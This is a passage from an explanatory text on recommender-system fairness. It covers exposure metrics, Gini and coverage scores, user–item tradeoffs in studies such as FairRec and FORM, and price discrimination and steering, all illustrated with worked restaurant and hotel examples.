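where the brackets mean rounding down. The score is the proportion of items that reach this minimum. If 1,000 diners see five restaurants each and the app has 400 restaurants, each should appear at least 12 times. That leaves only 200 of the 5,000 places to distribute freely, so the number of appearances will be almost equal. But the measure ignores position, so one restaurant could make all its appearances in first place and another in fifth. A platform could also set a lower minimum and distribute the remaining places by relevance, however unequal the result.

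The table compares the standards for an app with two noodle shops and two places in its list, using the logarithmic discount. Here 0.80 and 0.79 are assumed to be the same grade, and 0.60 a lower one. Each figure is the share of lists that put the better shop first.

| Standard | Relevance 0.80 and 0.79 | Relevance 0.80 and 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by relevance | 100% | 100% |
| Equal exposure | 50% | 50% |
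| Proportional to merit | 51% | 82% |
| Attention evened out over many lists | 51% on average across diners | 82% on average across diners |
| Equal expected exposure | 50% | 100% |
| Guaranteed number of appearances | Any share | Any share |

Every standard except sorting by relevance lets the app put two nearly identical shops first about equally often, so the choice among those standards matters most when shops really differ in quality. Proportionality seems the most reasonable for a marketplace because a small change in relevance never causes a large change in exposure, but it depends the most on measuring relevance correctly.

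### The Gini coefficient and coverage

With thousands of items, a platform needs a summary of how evenly it distributes exposure. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is a common one. If x₁ is the exposure of the least exposed item and xₙ that of the most exposed, then

Gini = Σⱼ (2j − n − 1)xⱼ / (n Σⱼ xⱼ).

It is 0 when all items get equal exposure and approaches 1 when one item out of very many gets everything.

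Coverage is the number of different items that appear on anyone's list, divided by the number in the catalogue. Long-tail coverage is the same ratio for the less popular items only, so it depends on where the platform draws the line between popular and unpopular.

Say ten diners each see one of five restaurants. If the restaurants appear 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7 times, the Gini coefficient is 0.64. If they appear 0, 0, 3, 3 and 4 times, it is 0.44. Coverage is 60 percent in both cases because it measures only the share of restaurants that appear at least once.

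Neither measure depends on merit. If the best and the worst restaurant swapped places, the Gini coefficient and the coverage would not change. A platform could also easily improve its coverage by showing each neglected restaurant once, at the bottom of the list of someone unlikely to order from it.

### Popularity bias and unfairness

Coverage and the Gini coefficient are also measures of popularity bias, which makes it easy to confuse the two ideas. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, find three meanings of popularity bias in earlier research. It can mean that the recommended items are popular on average, that recommendations are concentrated on a few items, or that users get more popular items than they usually choose. A measure of the last is popularity lift:

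lift(u) = (average popularity of u's recommendations − average popularity of u's past choices) / average popularity of u's past choices.

A listener whose past songs averaged 2,000 plays and whose recommended songs average 3,000 has a lift of 0.5.

Lift describes how well recommendations match a listener's habits, not what musicians deserve. It could be zero for every listener even if a service always plays one of two equally good unknown bands and never the other. It could also be high because popular songs suit people better, which might be fair by a merit standard. Still, *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (2026) cites studies in which popularity bias led to unfair treatment of long-tail items.

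Music streaming illustrates the difference between statistical bias and unfairness. Pitoura and colleagues mention a study of 330,000 users of a streaming service, in which female artists made up only 25 percent of the music people listened to. A service that gave female artists 25 percent of its recommendations would match that figure, so it would have no statistical bias. Whether it would be fair depends on why the figure is 25 percent. If women have had fewer chances to be heard, copying the figure continues the disadvantage.

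The distinction also matters for remedies. Schirmer and colleagues propose adjusting recommendations to each listener's taste for popular or obscure music. They argue that small creators have little power to demand change, but platforms care about their users' experience, so creators may benefit as a side effect. This is plausible for listeners who like obscure music but keep being recommended hits. However, listening histories partly result from earlier recommendations, and matching them would do little to help musicians whom the system has never played to anyone.

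### Where merit comes from

Merit has the same problem. Consider again the two equally appealing noodle shops that got orders from 8 and 2 percent of their appearances, because eight diners in ten looked at first place and only two in ten at tenth. If the platform uses these order rates as merit, the test of proportionality gives

0.8 / 0.08 = 0.2 / 0.02 = 10.

The shops pass perfectly, although one gets four times as much exposure as the other without justification. Orders equal exposure times appeal, so dividing exposure by orders cancels the exposure and leaves 1/appeal. Two equally appealing shops therefore pass however unequally the platform divides exposure between them.

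The proposals for merit standards partly avoid this problem by assumption. Singh and Joachims calculate with true relevance, but acknowledge that estimates from clicks may be biased and refer to methods that correct click data for position. Biega and colleagues use the system's predicted relevance as the best available substitute and assume it is proportional to true relevance. Correcting for position solves the noodle-shop case, since dividing each shop's order rate by the chance that a diner looked at it gives 0.1 for both. But it cannot help an item that nobody has seen, because that item has no orders and no exposure to divide them by.

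Merit is especially hard to judge for new items because they have little record. A restaurant with one order from five views has an order rate of 20 percent, but five views are too few to rank it confidently above a restaurant with 150 orders from 1,000 views, a rate of 15 percent. A merit standard would still give the new restaurant more exposure if the platform used the raw rates, or almost none if the platform assumed that unknown restaurants are bad. Equal exposure and a guaranteed minimum avoid this problem because they don't require a record. It therefore makes sense to guarantee new items a minimum amount of exposure until there is enough evidence to judge them on merit.

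Proportionality also requires a scale on which ratios are meaningful. "Twice as relevant" makes sense if relevance is the share of people who would find an item suitable, but less sense for star ratings. In an experiment with news articles, Singh and Joachims divided ratings on a 1-to-5 scale by 5. An article that every reader rated 1 therefore has a merit of 0.2 and deserves a fifth as much exposure as one that every reader rated 5.

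### One listing or many

Exposure formulas mostly count items, but providers gain or lose from that exposure. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, believe that fairness applies mainly to data about people. Singh and Joachims similarly write that, unlike job candidates, library books may not need strong rights when a reader is looking for one.

Suppose one company lists its kitchen under ten names, a family lists its restaurant under one, and all eleven listings are equally relevant. The company gets 91 percent of the total exposure if every listing gets an equal share, but 50 percent if each provider does. In the second case, each of the company's listings gets a tenth as much exposure as the family's.

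*Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021), which describes a shared test for search systems, offers a way to count by provider. It adds up an author's exposure across every document in the ranking that bears the author's name:

exposure(a) = Σₖ w(k) × [1 if a is an author of the document in position k, otherwise 0].

The weight w(k) is lower further down the ranking and when the reader is more likely to have stopped at an earlier document. The target is the exposure authors would get from shuffling equally relevant documents, so an author with ten relevant documents should get more exposure than an author with one.

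Counting by item is reasonable for researchers, who have to write each paper they list. It is less reasonable for a kitchen that can easily add another name, because it rewards the kitchen for splitting up its menu. Counting strictly by provider removes this incentive but treats a chain with a hundred real branches like a single café. A platform has to decide which listings offer customers something different before any exposure formula can produce sensible results.

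### Flaws in the measures themselves

Even with the right standard and accurate data, a fairness score can be misleading. Rampisela analyzed the fairness measures for individual items mathematically, tested them on real and artificial data, and found at least one flaw in each.

The most common is that the best or worst score on the scale may be impossible to reach. For example, 100 users with ten places each can see at most 1,000 items, so the coverage of a catalogue of 5,000 can never exceed 20 percent. If the lists include 600 different items, coverage is 12 percent, which sounds terrible. Rampisela's correction rescales the score between the worst and best results that are actually possible:

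corrected score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

The lowest possible number of different items is ten, when everyone sees the same list. The corrected coverage is therefore (600 − 10)/(1,000 − 10) = 0.60, so the system spreads its available places moderately well across different items. For the five restaurants that appear 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7 times, the highest possible Gini coefficient is 0.8, and the correction raises the score from 0.64 to 0.80.

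Some other flaws are specific to one measure:

- Entropy, which measures how evenly recommendations are spread, involves the logarithm of each item's share. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a single item that nobody sees makes the score impossible to calculate. This happened with all seven recommenders on all six datasets. Rampisela's correction counts only the items that appear.
- The guaranteed minimum rounds down to zero if there are fewer places than items. With 500 places and 600 restaurants, an app gets a perfect score even if every diner sees the same five. Rampisela found no way to fix this without changing the idea behind the measure.
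- A later version of the measure by Biega and colleagues uses weights that fall in a straight line to zero at the last place. The tenth restaurant in a list of ten then counts as if nobody could see it. A corrected version distinguishes it from the restaurants that are not on the list.

Coverage's indifference to quantity has an easy remedy, which is to use Jain's index instead:

Jain = (km)² / (n Σᵢ cᵢ²),

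where cᵢ is the number of times item i appears. If three users see two items each from a catalogue of five, and three items appear twice each, both coverage and Jain's index are 0.6. If the three items appear three times, twice and once, coverage is still 0.6 but Jain's index falls to 0.51.

Measures that combine exposure with relevance have worse problems. A measure derived from the work of Diaz and colleagues should range from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1. But with two users, three items and two places per list, a single round of recommendations can only score between 0.007 and 0.88. The best score isn't 0 because a fixed list must put one of two equally relevant items first.

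The scores fall in a narrower range when the catalogue is larger. In an artificial test with 1,000 users and 10,000 items, Rampisela began by recommending the same ten items to everyone, which were irrelevant to all but one user. By the end, every item appeared once, on the list of a user it suited. Although the lists went from about the worst possible to the best, five of the combined measures stayed between 0 and 0.0015, where 0 is perfect. The measures derived from the work of Biega and of Diaz were among them. They average over ten million pairs of user and item, and nearly all of these pairs involve neither exposure nor relevance.

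Scores from different measures are therefore not comparable. On data from the music service Last.fm, the recommender MultiVAE had a coverage of 0.68, which looks fairly good, and a Gini coefficient of 0.78, which looks bad. On a measure that compares each item's exposure with random exposure, it scored 0.00002, which looks almost perfect. These scores were all computed from the same lists, and MultiVAE ranked as the fairest of the seven recommenders on all three measures.

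Rampisela therefore advises using the original measures only to compare systems, and the corrected ones to judge how fair a single system is. Fairness and relevance should have separate scores, because measures that combine them tend to follow one or the other. When a single score is necessary, Rampisela proposes measuring how far a system is from the best balance of fairness and relevance that the data allow.

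The rescaling makes scores easier to interpret but doesn't change which system scores better. It makes little difference when the catalogue is large and the lists together have far more places than there are items. On the Last.fm data, with 2,823 items and about 18,600 places, it changed MultiVAE's Gini coefficient only from 0.781 to 0.775. It matters more when there are too few places for all the items, or when the catalogue is small, as it may be on a site that recommends insurance.

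Rescaling also cannot repair the relevance data. Researchers usually test recommenders on records of past behaviour and treat items that a user never rated or clicked on as irrelevant to that user. A good restaurant that the app has never shown to anyone therefore has no merit in the test data, and continuing to hide it counts as fair under a measure of exposure in proportion to merit.

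## What fairness to items costs users

If an app guarantees every restaurant some exposure, some diners will see a restaurant they like less than the one it displaced. Their loss depends on how much tastes vary, how long the lists are and how accurately the app predicts what they like. Researchers calculate the loss by writing the conflict as an optimisation problem in which one side receives a guarantee and the other gets the best outcome the guarantee allows.

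### The problem in symbols

Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, study a simple version in which the app shows each user a single item. Let w(i, j) be the value of showing item j to user i, such as the chance of an order, and let ρ(i, j) be the probability that the app shows it. The user's utility is

U(i) = Σⱼ ρ(i, j) w(i, j) / maxⱼ w(i, j),

which is the value the user gets as a share of what their favourite item would give them. The item's utility is

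I(j) = Σᵢ ρ(i, j) w(i, j) / Σᵢ w(i, j),

which is the value the item gets as a share of what it would get if the app showed it to everyone. Without this division, a restaurant that hardly anyone likes could claim as many orders as a popular one, and the app would have to show it to nearly everybody.

Let U_min be the utility of the worst-off user and I_min that of the worst-off item. Let I* be the highest I_min that the app could achieve if it ignored users altogether. The app then solves this problem:

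maximise U_min, subject to I_min ≥ γ × I*.

The number γ is the strictness of the guarantee. At γ = 0 the app can show all users their favourite, so U_min is 1. At γ = 1 the worst-off item does as well as it possibly could, and users get the best of whatever choices remain. The price of fairness is the share of the users' best outcome that this costs:

price = (U_min at γ = 0 − U_min at γ = 1) / (U_min at γ = 0).

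A price of 40 percent means that the worst-off user gets 60 percent of the value of their favourite.

### Opposed and identical tastes

Greenwood and colleagues illustrate the problem with two items, say a ramen shop and a steakhouse, and a small number ε. Half of the diners value the ramen shop at 1 − ε and the steakhouse at ε, and the other half have the opposite tastes. If the app shows all diners their favourite, each restaurant gets a share 1 − ε of all the orders it could get. No other set of recommendations would give the worse-off restaurant a larger share. Diners and restaurants both get their best outcome, so the price of fairness is zero.

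Now suppose that everyone prefers the ramen shop. If the app shows it with probability ρ, the steakhouse's utility is 1 − ρ, because the value ε cancels out when the formula divides by the total. A diner's utility is ρ plus a little from the steakhouse. Almost everything that one side gains therefore comes from the other, and

U_min + I_min ≤ 1 + ε.

With ε = 0.1, the strictest guarantee requires the app to show each restaurant half the time. A diner's utility is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.56, so the price of fairness is 44 percent. At γ = 0.5, the steakhouse gets a quarter of the appearances and the diner's utility is 0.78.

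Greenwood and colleagues prove a more general result for any number of items and two types of user who rank them in exactly opposite order. The price of fairness is lowest when the two types are equally common, and it rises as either type becomes dominant. They call the low price in a diverse population "free" fairness.

The theorem does not guarantee that users' losses fall to zero. Greenwood and colleagues point out that items neither type likes best can still limit the solution. Suppose a mediocre pizzeria joins an app with a steakhouse and a vegan café. Steak lovers value the steakhouse at 1, the pizzeria at 0.2 and the café at 0.1, while vegans value them at 0.1, 0.2 and 1. If all the diners are steak lovers, they lose 57 percent of the value they could get from recommendations under the strictest guarantee. With equal numbers of steak lovers and vegans, diners still lose 38 percent,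 because each time the app recommends the pizzeria, it displaces a restaurant the diner likes more.

Greenwood and colleagues conclude that a platform should apply an item guarantee to its whole population of users rather than to each submarket separately. A vegan café can get its guaranteed share of appearances from vegans without making recommendations worse for anyone. If the app also had to guarantee the café a share of appearances among steak lovers, it would lose this advantage.

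### Users whose tastes the platform misjudges

So far we have assumed that every user's tastes are known. A new user's tastes have to be estimated, and a natural estimate is the average of the known users' tastes. This makes new users look lukewarm about everything, so showing unpopular items to them seems to do the least harm.

Suppose a third of the diners in the last example are new, half of them steak lovers and half vegans. The app estimates that a newcomer values the steakhouse and the café at 0.55 each and the pizzeria at 0.2. Without a guarantee, it could show each newcomer the steakhouse or the café with equal probability, which would give every newcomer an average utility of 0.55. Under the strictest guarantee, it shows the pizzeria to newcomers every time and to known diners only about 21 percent of the time. By the app's estimates, the steakhouse gets more from a known steak lover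 than from a newcomer, whereas the pizzeria gets 0.2 from anybody, so the app fills the pizzeria's quota with newcomers, whose utility drops to 0.2.

Greenwood and colleagues call the damage the price of misestimation. It is the share of the worst-off user's utility that is lost because the app works from estimates and not from true preferences:

price of misestimation = (U_min with true preferences − U_min with estimates) / (U_min with true preferences).

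In the example, the price of misestimation is 45 percent without the guarantee and 68 percent with it. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, in a population of this kind, some optimal plan without a guarantee keeps this price at or below 50 percent. With the strictest guarantee, it can come arbitrarily close to 100 percent. This can happen even though the app is designed to protect the worst-off user, because it can only use its estimates of users' preferences.

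### A test with research papers

Greenwood and colleagues tested both results on a prototype that recommends new computer science papers from the preprint server arXiv. The users were researchers who had posted papers both before and during 2020, and the items were 14,307 papers from 2020. They measured a paper's value to a researcher by how similar its text was to that of the closest match among the researcher's earlier papers. This similarity weakly predicted whether the researcher would later cite the paper (adjusted R² of 0.09).

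Without a guarantee of fairness to items, on average more than 47 percent of papers had less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any user, even when there were as many users as papers.

To measure how much the item guarantee harms users, Greenwood and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 papers and 500 researchers at random and solved the problem for 50 values of γ. They then did the same with groups of researchers who had similar interests. The guarantee harmed users more in the similar groups, as the theory predicts. In the random samples, the harm was fairly low up to about γ = 0.9 and rose steeply after that. In this setting, a platform could give items most of the benefit of the strictest guarantee while avoiding most of the harm to users.

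The result for misjudged users did not match the theory's worst case. Greenwood and colleagues treated a tenth of the researchers as unknown and assigned them the average preferences of the others. The worst-off of these researchers already got such poor recommendations that the guarantee made little difference. With correct preferences, the worst-off user started with much better recommendations but lost more as the guarantee became stricter, so the gap between the two cases narrowed.

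That is weak reassurance for newcomers, who did badly either way. The finding also depends on the definition of fairness. In smaller samples, Greenwood and colleagues measured fairness by the sum of the three lowest utilities, and separately by the sum of the logarithms of everyone's utility, instead of by the utility of the worst-off individual. Under both measures, misestimation did more harm close to the strictest guarantee. The effect of diverse tastes held under both.

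### Longer lists

Few apps recommend only one item. Seputis, Timans and Verma (*Equity by Design?*, 2026) tested lists of one, five and ten items on three datasets: film ratings from MovieLens (943 users and 1,680 films), Amazon reviews (10,000 users and 10,000 products) and a simulation called SimRec (1,000 users and 1,000 providers). They measured a provider's benefit by the number of lists it appears on, and required every provider to get at least a fraction γ of the largest benefit that the lists could guarantee to every provider.

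With one item recommended per user, the guarantee barely reduced user utility on any dataset. With five items the reduction was clear, and with ten the strictest guarantee lowered average user utility by 15 to 25 percent compared with no guarantee. Elsewhere in the paper, Seputis and colleagues give a range of 10 to 30 percent for lists of five or ten.

A small example shows how fairness to items can start to make users worse off. Four diners use an app that lists a pizzeria, a ramen shop, a steakhouse and a curry house. Each diner has a different favourite, which they value at 1. The three diners who don't have the pizzeria as their favourite value it at 0.9, and every diner values the remaining restaurants at 0.3. If the app shows each diner one restaurant, it can show them all their favourites while showing each restaurant once.

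With two restaurants per list, the diners still have different favourites, but the ramen, steak and curry lovers all have the pizzeria as their second choice. If they all get it, the pizzeria appears on all four lists, which are worth 7.0 in total. If every restaurant must appear exactly twice, only one of these three diners can keep the pizzeria, and the total falls by 17 percent to 5.8. Seputis and colleagues explain their results similarly, saying that each additional place has to go to a less relevant item and that the losses add up when many users prefer the same few providers.

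In these tests, the guaranteed number of appearances also rises with the length of the list. When there are as many providers as users, the strictest guarantee with ten-item lists requires every provider to appear exactly ten times. The fall of 15 to 25 percent is therefore roughly the loss from making exposure completely equal. A fixed minimum becomes easier to meet as lists get longer. In the example with four diners, guaranteeing each restaurant one appearance takes nothing away from the diners even with two places per list, because showing all diners their favourite already meets the guarantee.

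Seputis and colleagues say that being fair to items without making users worse off depends on single-item lists and on having far more consumers than producers. In their example of 1,000 listeners and ten artists, each artist reaches at least 100 listeners and no listener is worse off. But that works only if each artist is the favourite of 100 people. If all 1,000 listeners have the same favourite, 900 of them are given an artist they like less. The datasets are also evidence against the second condition, since none has more users than items and the guarantee still left users hardly worse off with one-item lists. On the full MovieLens data that result is trivial, because 943 places cannot cover 1,680 films and the guaranteed minimum per film rounds down to zero. The Amazon and SimRec results are more informative, and they support Greenwood and colleagues' explanation that users' tastes are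 diverse.

### Groups of users and the platform's sales

An average can hide large losses for some groups, so Seputis and colleagues also divided users by film genre, by product category or into groups built into the simulation. A group's loss is the average share of relevance its members miss compared with their best possible lists. When the system maximised average utility or the utility of the worst-off individual, disadvantaged groups got 20 to 40 percent less relevance than advantaged ones.

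Seputis and colleagues then minimised conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst-affected fraction of groups. This narrowed the differences between groups without reducing overall utility much. When they compared solution methods, they set the fraction to 5 percent. With only 18 product categories, 5 percent is less than one group, so minimising the measure in effect protects the worst-off group, much like the maximin standard for users.

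They also report that moderate guarantees (γ of about 0.3 to 0.6) can improve sales. In a simulation with limited stock, spreading recommendations kept popular items from selling out early, so providers often sold a larger share of their stock. This benefit is plausible for second-hand clothes or restaurant tables, but would not apply to songs, which never run out.

The finding on the total value of sales is much weaker because Seputis and colleagues assumed that an item's value is inversely proportional to its popularity. Under that assumption, any rule that moves exposure towards unpopular items also moves it towards valuable ones, so the gain may come entirely from the assumption. They acknowledge this and say the result is not direct evidence about revenue in a real market. In their tests, they also assumed that every position in a list gets equal attention, used one fixed set of groups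 per dataset and did not compare the approach with most existing re-ranking methods.

### An allocation method with guarantees

Exact solutions to these problems take too long for a large platform, so researchers have looked for faster methods that still promise something to each side. Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *FairRec*, borrow one from the theory of dividing indivisible goods. Their algorithm treats places on lists as goods to share out among users. Let there be m users, n providers with one item each, and k places per list. The platform chooses a number α between 0 and 1 for the strength of the guarantee, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

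1. It makes ⌊αmk/n⌋ copies of each item. At α = 1 this is the highest minimum that all items could get.
2. It puts the users in an arbitrary order. They take turns, and each receives the most relevant item that still has copies left and is not already on their list.
3. This continues until the copies run out or the next user has nothing left to take.
4. If some lists still have empty places, the algorithm lifts the limit on copies and fills them with each user's most relevant remaining items, again in turns.

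Every provider gets at least one appearance. In Biswas, Patro and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms*, the same team proves that the share of providers who get the full minimum is at least

1 − ⌊αmk/n⌋ / (m + 1).

Users are guaranteed lists that are envy-free up to one item, which means that if a user would prefer someone else's list to their own, removing a single item from that list would end the envy. This follows from users taking turns to pick items. A user who picks earlier never envies one who picks later, because the earlier user picks first in every round. A later user may envy an earlier one, but removing the earlier user's first item ends the envy, because the later user's first pick comes before the earlier user's second, their second before the earlier user's third, and so on.

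This is a weak promise when lists are short. With one item per list it is always met, since removing the only item leaves nothing to envy. It also does not ensure that users share the losses evenly, which is what Patro and colleagues want from it, and who bears the loss depends on the arbitrary order in which users take turns. In the example with four diners, suppose the pizza lover goes first, followed by the ramen, steak and curry lovers. In the second round the pizza lover, who likes the other three restaurants equally, happens to take the ramen shop. The ramen lover then takes the last copy of the pizzeria and loses nothing compared with having no guarantee, while the steak and curry lovers each lose 32 percent. Neither of them would swap lists with the ramen lover or the pizza lover, because they would lose their own favourite, so the result is completely free of envy.

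Patro and colleagues tested FairRec on 11,172 users and 855 businesses in and around Manhattan from Google's local reviews, and on 1,892 listeners and 17,632 artists from Last.fm. With ordinary lists of the 20 most relevant items, the less exposed half of providers got 11 percent of total exposure on Last.fm. On the Google data, that half got 5 percent when a trained model predicted relevance and 32 percent when relevance was a business's rating divided by its distance. FairRec made exposure much more equal and, according to Patro and colleagues, kept users' lists almost as relevant. Popular providers lost exposure, and stronger guarantees further reduced both their exposure and the relevance of users' lists.

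Patro and colleagues compare the guarantee to a minimum wage, which protects the lowest earners without making everyone's income equal. They warn that uniform exposure could make recommendations much worse and discourage providers from improving. But at full strength (α = 1), their guarantee makes exposure nearly uniform. On the Google data, the guaranteed minimum is 261 appearances and the average is 261.3, so the comparison to a minimum wage fits only when α is well below 1.

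The later paper by Biswas and colleagues leaves the choice of α to the platform. It also tests different minimums for different providers, such as a higher one for businesses with better ratings. A slower version of the algorithm, FairRecPlus, swaps lists between users when this removes envy, which improves the recommendations without changing the guarantees. Like the simpler guaranteed minimum, both versions ignore an item's position in the list.

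### Adding the platform's revenue

FairRec ignores what the platform earns. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations*, make revenue the aim and fairness to both sides a condition. The platform first works out an ideal plan for items, using whatever definition of fairness it prefers, and an ideal plan for users, in which everyone gets the item that is best for them. It then solves the following problem:

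maximise expected revenue, subject to

outcome of each item ≥ δ_I × its outcome under the items' ideal plan,

outcome of each type of user ≥ δ_U × its outcome under the users' ideal plan.

Both δ_I and δ_U lie between 0 and 1. If the items' ideal plan would earn a restaurant €100 a day, setting δ_I = 0.2 guarantees it €20 a day.

The calculation requires the probability that each type of user will buy each item, which the platform must learn from its own recommendations. Chen and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm called FORM. When a user arrives, FORM solves the problem with its current estimates but relaxes the fairness conditions slightly, because strict conditions based on poor estimates could rule out the best plan. It then adds a small probability of showing each item, so that it keeps learning about them all.

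After seeing whether the user buys, FORM updates its estimates, correcting for how likely it was to show the item. A purchase of an item it had a one-in-twenty chance of showing counts as twenty purchases, to make up for the times it showed something else. As the estimates improve, FORM reduces both the relaxation and the random exploration. Chen and colleagues prove that, over T visits, the average shortfalls in revenue and in fairness shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as many visits.

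FORM was tested in 2,000 simulated visits, using Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. The simulation had 30 items, five types of user and lists of up to three items. FairRec and a similar method, TFROM, each reduced the platform's revenue by about 38 percent. With δ_I and δ_U both set to 0.2, FORM kept the loss within 10 percent.

FORM's setting of 0.2 guarantees only a fifth of the ideal outcome, while FairRec aims for the highest possible minimum exposure, so these figures don't show that FORM provides the same fairness with less loss. Chen and colleagues assigned the revenue from each item at random, and users' interests happened to fit well with the platform's in this data. A shop whose most profitable products suit its customers badly would face a harder trade-off between the two.

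Other re-ranking methods use penalties instead of guarantees. *CPFair* (Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo, 2022) scores recommendations by their total predicted relevance, minus weighted penalties for the gap in list quality between active and inactive users and the gap in exposure between popular and unpopular items. Averaged over eight datasets and four recommenders, penalizing only the item gap lowered accuracy from 0.2832 to 0.2756, while penalizing both gaps raised it to 0.2868. In the data from the review site Epinions, unpopular items made up about four-fifths of the catalogue, but with one recommender their share of places in the recommendation lists rose only from 0.9 to 1.5 percent.

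### What the optimisation leaves open

People have to decide how much users should give up for fairness to items, because a solver can only calculate how much users lose at each level of γ. People also have to define a fair result. For example, *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) describes a method that steers exposure towards a target distribution that someone must set in advance. *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings* (2026) notes that the available definitions of fairness are sometimes incompatible and that each contains moral judgements.

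One of these judgements is about what counts as a benefit to a provider. FairRec counts appearances, so showing a vegan café to a steak lover counts as much as showing it to a vegan. Greenwood and colleagues' main model counts the value of the match, so showing the café to the steak lover counts for very little. Rampisela makes a similar point about niche films: recommending them to a general audience gives them exposure but makes that audience less satisfied. Counting the value of matches seems better where providers depend on orders, but counting appearances has the advantage of working for new restaurants, which have no record.

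Designers also have to decide which users should get worse recommendations. Maximising the average across users allows large losses for a few people, while protecting the worst-off user can make everyone else's recommendations worse for the sake of one person whom the app cannot serve well. Unpopular items could go to the users who seem to mind them least, but these may be the users the app knows least about. Greenwood and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that this approach also gives people a reason to pretend to be pickier than they are. For example, a diner who sometimes orders from unfamiliar restaurants would be shown more unpopular ones than a diner who only orders ramen.

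The studies of guarantees calculate users' losses from predicted or simulated preferences, while Naghiaei and colleagues tested their lists on real interactions held back from training. None of them asked users whether they were worse off. Diners may like little-known restaurants more than predicted, in which case they lose less than calculated when shown them. They could also lose more than calculated if unfamiliar names make them distrust the list. A platform could find out by giving some users the lists with guarantees and others the ordinary ones, then comparing how satisfied they are and how often they come back.

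## Price discrimination and price steering: what they are and where they have been found

Price discrimination means charging different buyers different prices for an identical product when serving them costs the same. If the price depends on data about the individual buyer, it is personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing. In price steering, a recommender system shows some users more expensive items or places those items higher on their lists, which can make them pay more even though no price changes.

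### Three degrees and three conditions

*Does everyone have a price?* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes three degrees of price discrimination, a classification that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. In the first degree, the seller charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay. No seller knows that amount exactly, so economists use this case mainly as a benchmark. In the second degree, the price depends on the quantity. For example, a large box of cinema popcorn costs less per gram than a small one. The cinema needs no information about its customers because they choose the size themselves. In the third degree, the seller charges different groups different prices, as with discounts for students or children.

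Personalised pricing online is usually third-degree price discrimination, but the groups can be much narrower than "students". A shop could group customers by neighbourhood, device, past purchases and whether they have just come from a competitor's website. The more characteristics it uses, the smaller the groups and the closer the shop gets to first-degree discrimination. Loyalty cards can involve second-degree discrimination, since a free tenth coffee is a quantity discount, but a shop may also use the purchase records to decide who gets which offer, which is third-degree.

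Price discrimination works only if the seller can tell buyers apart, has enough market power to charge more than the cost of an extra sale, and can keep those who pay less from reselling to those who pay more. Online sellers often meet all three conditions. Sellers can identify customers through logins and cookies, some platforms have a strong market position, and a hotel room or a hot meal is hard to resell.

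### Five explanations for two prices

Suppose one neighbour pays €3 to have a meal delivered and the other pays €5 for a delivery from the same restaurant. The receipts alone don't show why:

- The second delivery may cost more, for example because the courier has to take a longer route. A difference that only reflects cost is not price discrimination. The same goes for insurers that charge riskier drivers more.
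- The second neighbour may have ordered ten minutes later, when few couriers were free. This is dynamic pricing, in which the price moves with supply, demand or time but is the same for everyone at a given moment.
- The app may have assigned the fees at random to find out how many orders it loses at €5. This is price discrimination in the broad sense, but it isn't personalised, because nothing about the buyers determines what they pay.
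- The listed fee may be €5 for both, but the app sent the first neighbour a €2 coupon. If it chose the recipient based on personal data, the effect is the same as that of a personalised price.
- The app may have predicted that the second neighbour would order anyway and raised the fee. This is personalised pricing in its plainest form.

People easily confuse personalised pricing with price changes caused by demand. *Personalised Pricing* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who returns to an airline's website and finds that the ticket price has risen. The airline may have recognised a keen customer, or the plane may have filled up.

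### Steering with one price per item

A booking site lists two equally good hotels, one at €100 and one at €160. In every group of guests, 70 percent book whichever hotel comes first and 30 percent book the other. The site puts the dearer hotel first for people with Mac computers and the cheaper one first for everyone else. On average,

Mac users pay 0.7 × 160 + 0.3 × 100 = €142,

other users pay 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 160 = €118.

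Mac users pay 20 percent more, although each hotel costs the same for everybody.

The gap between any two groups A and B splits into two parts. Let s_A(i) be the share of group A's purchases that go to item i, and p_A(i) the price that group A pays for it. Then

gap = Σᵢ s_B(i) × [p_A(i) − p_B(i)] + Σᵢ p_A(i) × [s_A(i) − s_B(i)].

The first sum, which comes from different prices for the same item, is zero here, so the whole €24 comes from the groups buying different items, which is the second sum. A positive second sum doesn't prove steering, because one group may prefer more expensive hotels.

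A site can steer people without intending to treat any group differently. Suppose it ranks hotels by expected revenue, the chance of a booking times the price. Anna has a 6 percent chance of booking the €100 hotel and a 5 percent chance of booking the €160 hotel. Ben's chances are 6 and 3 percent. The expected revenue from the cheaper hotel is €6 for both of them, while the more expensive one would bring in €8 from Anna and €4.80 from Ben. Both are more likely to book the cheaper hotel, but Anna sees the more expensive one first because price puts her off less. The Uber Eats ranking, which takes the size of the bill into account, could have a similar effect.

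Steering is hard to tell apart from ordinary personalisation. A shop that shows a customer more expensive laptops may be trying to get them to spend more, or may have correctly inferred that they want a better laptop. Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, point out that shops often sort by a vague criterion such as "Best Match", so customers have no objective order to compare their lists with.

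### Estimating what a buyer will pay

To personalise a price p, a seller with a cost of c per sale would choose the price that maximises

(p − c) × P(purchase at price p, given what the seller knows about the buyer).

Suppose each delivery costs an app €2. At a fee of €3, 90 percent of its regular customers and 80 percent of its occasional customers order. At €5, 80 percent of regular customers still order, but only 20 percent of occasional customers do. The app's average profit per regular customer is €0.90 at the €3 fee and €2.40 at the €5 fee. Its average profit per occasional customer is €0.80 at €3 and €0.60 at €5. If the two groups are the same size, charging regular customers €5 and occasional customers €3 earns an average of €1.60 per customer, compared with €1.50 from charging everyone €5, the better single fee. A seller can therefore profit from charging its most loyal customers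 more.

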